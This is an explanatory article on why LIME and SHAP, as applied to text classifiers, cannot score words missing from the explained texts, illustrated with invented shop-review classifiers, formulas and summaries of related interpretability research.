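# Why LIME and SHAP miss what a text classifier has learned when the texts they are given do not contain it

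## How do LIME and SHAP decide which words mattered?

LIME and SHAP are two methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. Given a single document, each method scores the words in it by estimating how far each word pushed the model's output up or down. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) dates from 2016 and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) from 2017, and both are still heavily used. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing the original LIME article by January 2025. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, describe LIME and SHAP as the most widely adopted methods of their kind, and run them on classifiers of hateful and offensive posts in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses SHAP as a baseline for finding the words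 that make a request to an AI system unsafe. Both methods work from texts that a user supplies, which limits what they can reveal about a model as a whole.

### What a text classifier puts out

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail. It learns to do this from training data, usually a large set of texts already labeled with the right class. Suppose an online shop trains a classifier on its product reviews to sort them into positive and negative. For each new review, the classifier computes a probability for each class, say 0.90 for negative and 0.10 for positive, and assigns the class with the higher probability.

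Explainers often work with log-odds instead. If $p$ is the probability of a class, its log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5, positive when $p$ is higher and negative when it is lower. In SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a worked example from the software's documentation, a classifier gives a film review a probability of 0.924 of being positive, which is 2.50 in log-odds. The conversion helps because the same evidence can change a probability by different amounts. Evidence worth 2 units of log-odds raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but another 2 units raise it only to 0.98, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a score of 2 means the same thing whatever the text's starting probability.

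A simple linear classifier has one weight for each word in its vocabulary, so anyone with access to the weights can see which words count. Neural networks have no such list. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, has roughly 340 million parameters, and none of them is the weight of a single word such as *refund*. An explainer therefore tests the trained classifier from the outside. It submits texts, records the outputs and infers from the changes which words made a difference, so the same procedure works for almost any classifier.

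Explanations are needed even when a classifier is highly accurate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME. The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

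### LIME: delete words and fit a line

Suppose the invented shop classifier uses a simple rule to compute the probability that the review "Battery died, want refund" is negative. It starts at 0.10, adds 0.50 if "refund" is present and 0.30 if "died" is present, and ignores the other two words. The full review then scores 0.90. LIME has no access to the rule and has to recover it by querying the classifier.

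It begins by listing the distinct words of the review, of which there are four. As Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the procedure, LIME next draws a random number between one and four, picks that many words at random and deletes them. If a word occurs ten times in the text, all ten occurrences go. LIME sends the remainder to the classifier, notes the probability that comes back, and repeats the whole step, by default until it has 5,000 variants. For a four-word review most of these are duplicates, and four of the possible variants look like this:

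| Text sent to the classifier | Words deleted | Probability of "negative" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| died want refund | battery | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| battery died want | refund | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| battery refund | died, want | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| battery | died, want, refund | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The last column reflects how close each variant is to the original. LIME is meant to describe the classifier's behaviour around this particular review, so a variant that keeps most of the review counts for more. Mardaoui and Garreau show that the weight depends only on how many words are gone, whichever words they are. With $s$ of $d$ distinct words deleted, it is

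$$\exp\left(\frac{-\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$, the bandwidth, sets how fast the weight falls off. The default is 0.25, which yields the figures in the table.

Finally, LIME fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's probability for each variant from a row of ones and zeros marking which words are present. The model's coefficients are the explanation. Here they are 0.50 for "refund", 0.30 for "died" and zero for "battery" and "want", so LIME has recovered the classifier's rule, apart from a tiny distortion from the fitting method.

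Ribeiro and colleagues treat the task as a search for the simple model $g$ that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $x$ is the text to explain, and $f$ is the probability the classifier gives to the class in question. Each $z$ is a variant of the text, and $z'$ is the same variant written as ones and zeros. The candidate explanation $g$ comes from a family $G$ of simple models, in this case linear ones, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight. The first part of the total, called the loss, is the weighted sum of squared gaps between the classifier's probabilities and the simple model's predictions. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use it to rule out any explanation with more than a fixed number of words, and LIME's software shows ten by default. The explanation is the $g$ with the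 smallest total.

The invented rule suits LIME unusually well, because each word adds a fixed amount to the probability. Most real classifiers also respond to combinations of words, so no linear model fits every variant. The coefficients are then a compromise that depends on the variants' weights. In one experiment by Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" received a negative coefficient with a bandwidth near 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

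Removing the highlighted words and running the classifier again is a direct but rough way to check an explanation. The *TextExplainer* tutorial for eli5, another software library that implements LIME, does this with a newsgroup post about kidney stones. The classifier gave the post a 0.995 probability of belonging to the medical group. Without "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain", "recall" and "tech", that probability dropped to 0.376, and the classifier rated a group on Christianity more likely.

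### SHAP: share out the output among the words

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory. Several players cooperate and earn a payout, and the question is how much of it each player deserves. The Shapley value answers by imagining the players joining one at a time. It records how much the payout grows when a given player joins, and averages that amount over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to machine learning. For a text, the words are the players and the classifier's output is the payout. The score of word $i$ is

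$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all words in the text, $S$ is any subset that leaves out word $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of words in $S$. $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change in output from adding word $i$ to $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in $N$ in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

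Two words are few enough to work through by hand. Let the invented shop classifier receive the review "Never broke", and let its log-odds for "positive" be as follows:

| Words present | Log-odds of "positive" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| never | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| broke | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| never, broke | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The two words can come in two orders, and each order counts for one half. If "never" comes first, it moves the log-odds from 0 to −0.4, a change of −0.4. If it comes second, it moves them from −2.0 to 1.0, a change of 3.0. Its score is the average of these changes, 1.3. For "broke", the changes are −2.0 when it comes first and 1.4 when it comes second, so its score is −0.3.

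The two scores add up to 1.0, the difference between the output with no words (0.0) and the output for the full review (1.0). In SHAP, the output with no words is called the base value. In the documentation's film review, the base value is −0.25 and the output is 2.50, so the scores of all the words add up to 2.75.

This exact sum is one of three properties that Lundberg and Lee require of the scores. Another is that a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero. The third, consistency, is that if a word contributes at least as much in one classifier as in another, whatever other words are present, its score in the first must not be lower. They proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only the Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's scores are not guaranteed to have all three, because its designers chose the closeness weights by judgement.

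Calculating scores with this guarantee exactly requires every subset of the text's words, and a text of 20 different words has more than a million. In practice, SHAP estimates the scores from a sample. One version, Kernel SHAP, is very close to LIME. It queries the classifier on variants of the text with words deleted and fits a weighted linear model to the results, but it uses different weights. For a four-word text, LIME gives a variant with one word deleted more than six times the weight of a variant with three words deleted, while Kernel SHAP weights the two equally. SHAP therefore counts a word's effect when it stands almost alone as much as its effect in a nearly complete text.

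### What it means for a word to be missing

The formula needs a definite value for $v(S)$, the classifier's output when only the words in $S$ are present. But a classifier has no setting for a missing word, so someone has to choose what to put in its place. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that Lundberg and Lee's theorem holds only once that choice is fixed, and that the choice affects the scores.

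One option is to delete or cover the word. LIME deletes words by default. For classifiers that depend on word order, it can instead replace each one with a dummy word, so that the other words keep their places. SHAP's standard tool for text replaces each hidden piece with a mask, a special marker that stands in for hidden words when some language models are trained. If the model has no such marker, the tool inserts an ellipsis.

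The choice of substitute affects how much the words seem to matter. The classifier in SHAP's film-review example gives the sentence "I like this movie." log-odds of 5.16 for "positive". The log-odds fall to 0.60 when the model's own mask replaces "like" and "this", but only to 4.22 when a single ellipsis replaces them. The two words therefore account for 4.56 with the mask and 0.94 with the ellipsis, even though the classifier and the sentence are the same.

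The other option is to substitute values from background data, a set of reference texts. This suits classifiers that receive a text as a row of numbers, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. To treat a word as missing, SHAP replaces its number with the word's numbers in the reference texts and averages the resulting outputs. If the reference is a single row of zeros, this has the same effect as deleting the word. Otherwise, the score compares the text with a typical reference text.

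If a classifier is linear and words are assumed to occur independently of one another, a word's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value in the text and its average value in the background data. Suppose a linear classifier gives "broke" a weight of −2 per occurrence, and a review contains the word once. Against a background of zeros, "broke" scores −2. If a quarter of the background reviews contain the word once, its average value is 0.25 and its score is −2 × (1 − 0.25), or −1.5. A word that is not in the text can also receive a score if it occurs in the background data, as "bad" does in SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, which uses training reviews as the background.

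### One text or the whole classifier

The steps described so far produce a local explanation, which is a set of word scores for the classifier's output on one text. In "Never broke", the word "broke" scores only −0.3, but the same classifier's output changes by −2.0 when "broke" stands alone. Both figures are correct, but the first describes only the word's part in one review, so it doesn't show that the classifier hardly uses the word in general.

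A claim about the whole classifier, such as that it relies on "broke" to recognise negative reviews, covers all the texts it might receive. Analysts often try to support such claims by combining many local explanations into a global ranking of words. But an explanation that is accurate for one text may not hold for others. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they noted that features that matter globally may not matter in a given local context, and vice versa.

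A textbook chapter, *LIME*, applies the method to a decision tree that detects spam among YouTube comments. The tree gives "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99, which falls to 0.17 in the variants without "channel!", so LIME puts all the weight it reports on that word. For the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy", LIME gives no word any weight, because no deletion changes the predicted class. The second explanation is as faithful to the tree as the first, but it doesn't show that the tree relies on "channel!", because the comment does not contain that word.

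## Why can they not credit a word that is missing from the text?

LIME and the versions of SHAP that delete or mask words score words using only the classifier's outputs on a supplied text and on reduced versions of that text. If the text does not contain "refund", neither do the reduced versions. The outputs therefore do not show how the classifier's output changes when "refund" appears, so these methods cannot compute a score for the word.

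### Two classifiers with the same explanation

Two hypothetical classifiers, A and B, return the same probabilities for every text without the word "refund". When the word is present, A treats it as strong evidence of a negative review, while B ignores it. An analyst uses LIME to explain each classifier's output on an invented film review, "Great cast but boring plot". The review has five distinct words, so deletion can produce at most 2⁵ = 32 texts, counting the full review and the empty text. None of them contains "refund", so A and B return the same probability for each. LIME therefore fits its linear model to the same numbers for both classifiers and produces the same five scores.

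The argument holds for any explainer of this kind. Let $R(x)$ be the set of all texts that deletion can produce from a text $x$, including $x$ itself, and let $E(f,x)$ be the explanation of classifier $f$ on $x$. The explainer uses $f$ only through its outputs on $R(x)$. Apart from chance differences in which variants it draws, it follows that

$$f(z)=f'(z)\ \text{ for all } z\in R(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad E(f,x)=E(f',x).$$

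Changing how the explainer turns outputs into scores doesn't help. Raising LIME's 5,000 variants to 5 million would only repeat the same 32 texts more often, and exact Shapley values would use the same 32 outputs as estimated ones. Masking words instead of deleting them adds a marker to the queries, but not the word "refund". Explaining a thousand more reviews doesn't help either if none of them contains the word.

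LIME cannot credit a missing word because of how it samples. It represents the text as a row of ones and zeros, and Ribeiro and colleagues draw each variant from the nonzero entries, so an entry that starts at zero stays at zero. Since no variant contains a new word, Mardaoui and Garreau simplify their mathematics by dropping every word outside the text and keeping only what they call the local dictionary.

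The argument applies in full only when deleting words cannot create the missing feature, and deletion can create a phrase. For example, deleting "very" from "not very good" creates "not good". A classifier that responds to "not good" may then change its output, and the explainer will spread the effect over the three words because it has no separate score for the phrase.

LIME's variants also differ from the real texts most similar to the one being explained. Rahnama describes a 2019 study with Henrik Boström that compared the two on 717 newsgroup posts. For each post, they took LIME's variants and an equal number of the nearest real posts, and tested whether both samples could come from the same distribution. With 20 variants or more, the test rejected this for all 717 posts. The test does not show why the samples differ, but vocabulary is one obvious difference. Some of the real reviews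 closest to a complaint about a kettle may well contain "refund", but a variant made by deleting words from the complaint can contain it only if the complaint does.

### What an explanation can rule out

The case of A and B is part of the wider question of how much anyone can infer about a model from explanations of single outputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this question. It starts with a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ that represents what the user already knows about the model, for example that it is a decision tree. The model's output at a point $x_0$ narrows the class to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the functions that give the same output there. The explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the functions that also have the same explanation.

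They call an explanation informative if this last step can restrict the model's behaviour on other data. Let $S$ be a random sample of points, and let $\mathcal{F}|_S$ be all the combinations of outputs that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can give on it. For a large enough sample, the condition is

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0.$$

There must be some chance of drawing a sample whose explanation rules out a combination of outputs that the prediction alone leaves possible.

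For the film review, A and B both belong to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, so the user cannot tell from the explanation which of them produced it. The explanation can still be informative in other ways. A negative score for "boring", for example, may exclude a third classifier that treats the word as praise.

Günther and colleagues go further and prove that SHAP explanations are completely uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth. Their version of SHAP averages over background data, so its scores at $x_0$ depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can put each point of a sample in its own tiny region, where no point shares a coordinate with $x_0$, and give that point any output without changing the scores at $x_0$. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it can isolate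 only a limited number of points this way. SHAP is therefore informative for trees with a known limit on their depth.

The negative result also covers additive models, whose output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, if those functions are trees of unlimited depth. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in an additive model, so even perfectly accurate local scores can leave the model's behaviour on other inputs undetermined. The same theorem holds for any finite number of explanations.

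Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data and leave text to future work. Their proof does not apply directly to text, because it needs sample points that share no coordinate with $x_0$. If we represent each text as a row of word counts, almost any two texts share thousands of coordinates, because both have a zero for every word that neither contains. The argument about A and B does not need this condition, but it proves less, because it covers only features that are missing from the queries.

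On numerical data, a user who knows that a model is linear can reconstruct it completely from its output at one point and its gradient, which lists the slope for every feature. With text, deleting words gives the equivalent of a slope only for the words that are present. Even if the user knows that the classifier is linear, the weight of a missing word such as "refund" could have any value.

### Why the formulas return zero

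The requirement that missing features score zero, one of SHAP's three properties, has the name missingness. Lundberg and Lee describe an input by a row of simplified features $x'$, in which 1 means that a feature is present and 0 that it is missing. The property is

$$x'_i=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\phi_i=0.$$

For a text represented by word counts, LIME turns a row of 1s and 0s back into a text by restoring a word's original count for a 1 and setting it to zero for a 0. The original count of "refund" in the film review is already zero, so both settings produce the same text. Adding "refund" to any subset $S$ of the review's words also leaves the classifier's output unchanged. If $i$ is "refund", then $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=0$ for every $S$, so its Shapley value, which is an average of these differences, is zero.

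"Refund" would get the same zero if the classifier gave it an enormous weight, so the zero is not evidence that the word is unimportant. Software that lists only the words in the text does not print the zero. Lundberg and Lee note that missingness holds for all six older methods they unify in one framework, including LIME.

For LIME, Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the values that the scores approach as the number of variants grows. If a model outputs 1 when one particular word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word a score of 0. They also proved that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Together, these results mean that LIME recovers the weights of a model that adds a fixed amount for each word present. But if a word is not in the text, its part of the sum is zero in every variant, so LIME cannot recover its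 weight.

Another of their examples shows that a missing word can also affect the scores of words that are present. A small decision tree outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ equal to 1 when these three words are present, in that order, the output is

$$z_1+(1-z_1)\,z_2z_3.$$

In a review without "food", $z_1$ is zero in every variant, so the formula reduces to $z_2z_3$. A tree that never checks for "food" has the same formula and so gets the same explanation. If "everything" is missing as well, the output is zero for every variant. LIME then gives "about" a score of zero, although the word is in the review and the tree uses it in other reviews.

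Many linear text classifiers use TF-IDF values instead of simple presence. TF-IDF multiplies a word's count in the text by a factor that is larger for words that occur in few documents. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, the values are then scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Deleting some words therefore raises the values of the others, and LIME no longer returns the exact weights. For a word with weight $\lambda_j$ and TF-IDF value $\phi(\xi)_j$ in the text $\xi$, the score is approximately

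$$1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi(\xi)_j.$$

The constant is 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36, where 1.22 and 1.15 are approximate averages of how much deleting words inflates the remaining TF-IDF values. The derivation assumes that all variants count equally and that LIME does not limit the number of words it reports, but the formula closely matched 100 runs at LIME's default bandwidth on a document with 29 distinct words. A missing word has a TF-IDF value of zero, so the formula gives zero for it whatever its weight.

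### An invented product classifier and a film review

Suppose the invented online shop now uses a linear classifier, trained on its product reviews, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier starts at log-odds of 0 for "positive" and, for each of six words, adds a fixed weight if the word occurs in the review. All other words have a weight of zero.

Two invented texts are enough to test the explainers: the film review "Great cast but boring plot" and the product review "Great price but arrived broken, want refund". The table lists the scores when the explainer deletes words and works with log-odds.

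| Word | Weight in the classifier | Score in the film review | Score in the product review |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | −3.0 | none | −3.0 |
| broken | −2.5 | none | −2.5 |
| sturdy | +2.0 | none | none |
| great | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| boring | −0.5 | −0.5 | none |
| plot | +0.1 | +0.1 | none |

SHAP returns these scores because adding "great" to any subset of the other words raises the log-odds by 1.5, so the average over all orders is also 1.5. The same reasoning applies to every other word. LIME returns the same scores, apart from a slight shrinkage caused by its fitting method, because a linear model with these scores as coefficients fits every variant perfectly, regardless of the closeness weights. By default, LIME explains probabilities instead of log-odds, which would change the size of the scores, but "refund" would still have no score in the film review.

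Each explanation is correct for its text. The scores for the film review add up to its full log-odds, 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is a probability of 0.75 of being positive. Yet "great", the word with the highest score, is only the fourth heaviest in the classifier. The three heavier words, "refund", "broken" and "sturdy", do not appear in the explanation. If the shop changed the weight of "refund" from −3.0 to +3.0, the classifier would treat complaints as praise, but its output for the film review and the explanation would both stay the same.

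Checking the quality of the fit would not expose the gap. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful an explanation is from the same variants that LIME used to produce it. The film review's explanation would score almost perfectly on that measure, because none of those variants contains "refund". They acknowledge a related limit for images. LIME explains an image classifier by hiding patches of the picture, and they point out that this cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", since no single patch accounts for the overall colour.

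### When background data supply the word

The exception is SHAP with background data, which can score a word that the text lacks. The film review does not contain "refund", so the word's value is 0. SHAP can replace that 0 with values from other texts, some of which contain the word and so have a value of 1.

The missingness property still holds, but relative to the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that a feature scores zero if its value in the input equals its reference value. If "refund" occurs in some of the background texts, its average value there is above zero and differs from its value in the film review, so it can get a nonzero score even though the review does not contain it. Conversely, if every background text contains "plot", the word scores zero in a linear classifier even though it is in the review.

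The earlier rule for SHAP scores in linear classifiers follows from the output with only the words in $S$ known. With weights $w_j$, a starting value $b$ and words treated as independent, this output is

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\bar{x}_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the value of word $j$ in the text and $\bar{x}_j$ its average in the background data. When word $j$ joins $S$, its average gives way to its actual value, and the output changes by the same amount whatever else is in $S$:

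$$\phi_j=w_j(x_j-\bar{x}_j).$$

Lundberg and Lee give this formula with a base value of $b$, but the scores add up to the output only if the base value is the average output on the background data, $b+\sum_j w_j\bar{x}_j$.

If 10% of the background texts contain "refund", the word's score for the film review is −3.0 × (0 − 0.10) = +0.3. The score is positive because the word lowers the log-odds of the background texts by 0.3 on average but does not lower those of the film review. If the background texts are instead film reviews that never contain the word, the score is −3.0 × (0 − 0) = 0. The next table shows all six scores for the film review, with invented word frequencies in brackets.

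| Word | Background of zeros | Product reviews as background | Film reviews as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0 | +0.30 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| broken | 0 | +0.20 (8%) | 0 (0%) |
| sturdy | 0 | −0.20 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| great | +1.50 | +1.05 (30%) | +0.90 (40%) |
| boring | −0.50 | −0.49 (2%) | −0.40 (20%) |
| plot | +0.10 | +0.10 (0%) | +0.05 (50%) |
| Base value | 0 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Sum | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

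Each column adds up to the classifier's actual output, so all three are valid SHAP explanations of the same prediction. They differ because each compares the review with a different reference. The positive score of "refund" in the middle column means that the word's absence made the review look more positive, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the classifier treats "refund" as praise.

Such scores can matter in practice. SHAP's documentation takes its example with "bad" from a long, enthusiastic review of the film *Twelve Monkeys*, and says that what is missing from a text is often as important as what is in it.

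But a missing word's score depends on both its weight and how common the word is. If a share $p$ of the background texts contains the word once, its score has size $|w_j|p$ in a text without it and $|w_j|(1-p)$ in a text that contains it once. At 10%, "refund" scores −2.7 when present and 0.3 when missing. The score of 0.3 is smaller in size than the score of "boring" in the table, although the weight of "refund" is six times as large. At 1%, "refund" would score only 0.03 when missing.

 

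A rare word may be missing from the background data because common versions of SHAP draw only a random sample of background texts. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) attributes part of the randomness in SHAP's scores to this sampling. If 1% of the texts in a large dataset contain "refund", a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). "Refund" would then score zero in the film review.

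The scores also depend on the assumption that words occur independently. Suppose the background is half film reviews and half product reviews, with "plot" in 50% of the texts, "refund" in 10%, and no text containing both. For these two words alone, the formula gives "refund" +0.30 and "plot" +0.05 in the film review. Lundberg and Lee's original definition instead averages only over background texts that match the words already known. Once "plot" is known to be present, "refund" must be missing, so "plot" receives part of the credit and the scores become about +0.15 for "refund" and +0.20 for "plot". LMU's *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation)* lecture slides note that practical versions such as Kernel SHAP use the simpler calculation, which ignores such links between words.

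None of this helps with SHAP's standard tool for text, which masks pieces of the supplied text and scores only those pieces. It therefore cannot score "refund" when explaining the film review. Background data remove this limit only because they add the word to the queries from other texts.

### When the missing word is the reason

Sometimes the absence of a feature is the main evidence for a class. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this in image classifiers and calls it "encoded absence". A unit in a neural network encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. For example, a network may identify an Irish setter partly by the lack of a snout typical of other breeds. By the same definition, the invented shop classifier's output for "positive" encodes the absence of "refund".

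To isolate the effect, Hesse and colleagues hand-built a small network that detects motion. One of its outputs rises with rightward movement and falls with leftward movement. When the input contained only rightward movement, standard explanation methods did not show that leftward movement would have lowered the output. This dependence appeared when the researchers explained the same output on an input with movement in both directions. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018), an older approach, searches for features whose absence is critical to a classification.

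Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, created a text classification task in which one class has no identifying word. They began with 10,000 ten-word sentences that contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other. In a second version, they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the presence or absence of "John" determined the class. Classifiers could still learn the task with perfect accuracy.

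The researchers wanted to know how much explanations vary between classifiers that perform equally well. For each dataset, they trained 200 copies of the language model RoBERTa with identical settings but different random seeds, which changed details such as the order of the training sentences. In the experiment with the two names, they kept 100 equally accurate copies and compared their explanations of 80 texts. They measured stability by correlating each copy's word scores for a text with the average scores of the other copies. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and random explanations would give about 0.

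They used layer-wise relevance propagation, not LIME or SHAP. This method passes the classifier's output backwards through the layers of the network and divides it among the words, without deleting any. But like a deletion-based explainer, it can score only words that are in the text.

When each class had its own name, stability was close to perfect, and in a sentence with "John" only the name received a high score. Stability in the second class fell to around 0.7 when that class had no name of its own. The average scores there were flatter, and were highest at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. In one example, where "today" replaced "John", no word stood out as the name had.

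The method's conservation rule helps to explain this pattern. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that the scores in each layer add up to the classifier's output, so the output must be divided among words that are present, even if a missing word is the reason for it. Deletion would probably have given different scores. If a classifier relied on "John" alone, deleting words from a sentence without the name would hardly change its output, and LIME would score every word close to zero.

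A stability of 0.7 is still far above chance, so explanations of 100 classifiers can agree fairly well on the scores of words that do not determine the class. But stability measures whether explanations agree, not whether they are right. Loncour and colleagues also acknowledge that the random replacements could make sentences incoherent. Some classifiers may have responded to the out-of-place word, in which case the higher scores around it would partly reflect a clue they really used.

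## How do the chosen texts shape a ranking for the whole classifier?

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues note that many common tools build a makeshift global ranking from local explanations. The tools average each feature's absolute score over the training data and sort the features by the result, an approach the researchers argue may not always be appropriate. With text, the ranking depends on how the scores are combined, which words appear in the explained texts, and how often they appear.

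### Adding or averaging the scores

Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute score of word $j$ in text $i$, or zero if the word has no score there. Absolute values stop positive and negative scores from cancelling out. The simplest global score is the sum over all $n$ explanation texts, and the main alternative divides that sum by $n_j$, the number of texts in which the word has a score:

$$\text{sum}_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_{ij},\qquad \text{mean per occurrence}_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_{ij}.$$

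The sum favours frequent words, because a word's total grows a little with every text that contains it. Dividing by $n$ instead of $n_j$ leaves the sum's ranking unchanged, since every word's total shrinks by the same factor. *TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023), a method for comparing language models, combines both rules in one formula by multiplying the sum by a factor $C(w)$. Setting $C(w)$ to 1 gives the traditional sum, and setting it to one over the word's number of occurrences removes the effect of frequency.

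Suppose an analyst explains the shop classifier's predictions on 100 product reviews, again using deletion and log-odds. Each of the six words appears at most once per review.

| Word | Weight in the classifier | Product reviews with the word | Sum | Mean per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | −3.0 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| broken | −2.5 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| sturdy | +2.0 | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| great | +1.5 | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
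| boring | −0.5 | 0 | none | none |
| plot | +0.1 | 0 | none | none |

Ranking the four words with a score by their sums puts "great" first and "refund" last, although "refund" has the largest weight. Ranking them by the mean per occurrence restores the true order. The sum correctly measures how much each word moved the classifier's output across these 100 reviews, but that depends partly on the reviews. If customers began to ask for refunds twice as often, the sum for "refund" would rise from 30 to 60 without any change to the classifier.

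Nobody can read off a real neural network's weights to see whether a word ranks high because its scores are large or because it appears often. Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, summed LIME scores over 1,000 randomly chosen film reviews to rank words for classifiers of such reviews. For one type of network, the top three words were "plot", "excellent" and "liked". Chen and Ji treat "plot" as an irrelevant word that makes the classifier's predictions unreliable. But film reviewers often mention the plot, so small scores across many reviews could also have put the word in the top three.

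The mean per occurrence assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs, as van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) point out in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*. If a word is decisive for one class but also appears in texts about other subjects, those texts lower its average. In practice the mean also tends to favour rare words, because any error in the score of a word that occurs only once is not averaged out.

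For classifiers with many classes, a further proposed rule multiplies a frequency-based score by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is close to 1 if a word's scores concentrate in one class and close to 0 if they spread evenly over many. This lowers the ranking of words such as "the", which get small scores across classes.

### Picking texts with SP-LIME

The article that introduced LIME also contains a method for describing a whole classifier, called SP-LIME (for "submodular pick"). Ribeiro and colleagues define the global importance of a word in it as

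$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_{ij}}.$$

*L2GTX* (2026), a method for explaining time-series classifiers, adapts the same formula. Taking square roots doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so SP-LIME ranks the shop's words as the sum does and favours frequent words just as much. Its scores are 7.7 for "great", 7.1 for "broken", 6.3 for "sturdy" and 5.5 for "refund".

The square root matters in the next step. SP-LIME is meant for a person who has time to read only a few explanations, and it looks for the set $V$ of texts with the largest value of

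$$c(V)=\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists\, i\in V: W_{ij}>0\bigr]\,I_j.$$

Each word adds its importance once, however many of the chosen texts contain it, so a text that only repeats words already shown adds nothing. The square root narrows the gap between common and less common words, so one very common word is less likely to outweigh several others. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the text that raises the total most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total.

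Ribeiro and colleagues tested how much the choice of texts matters, using the classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. They showed crowd workers ten explanations per round and asked them to mark words that the classifier should not use. Over three rounds, the workers removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME picked the texts and 157 when they were picked at random. The classifiers retrained without the removed words were also more accurate with SP-LIME's texts than with random ones, when tested on a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects.

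### Adjusting for the other words in a text

NormLIME, which Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, developed for neural networks, also takes account of how much the other features in a local explanation count. If $E_j$ is the set of texts whose explanations use word $j$, its global score is

$$S_j=\frac{1}{|E_j|}\sum_{i\in E_j}\frac{W_{ij}}{\sum_k W_{ik}}\,W_{ij}.$$

The fraction is the word's share of all the absolute scores in that text. Because the formula averages over the texts that use the word, appearing in more texts does not in itself raise a word's score, and a rare word can rank high because of one text in which its share is large. A feature that no local explanation uses gets a score of zero by definition.

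A word's NormLIME score therefore depends on the other words in the texts where it appears. In the invented film review "Great cast but boring plot", the absolute scores add up to 2.1, and "great" contributes 1.5 × 1.5/2.1, or about 1.07. In "Great price but arrived broken, want refund", they add up to 7.0, and "great" contributes only 0.32. The classifier gives "great" the same weight in both, but NormLIME ranks it higher in film reviews because they contain little else that the classifier responds to.

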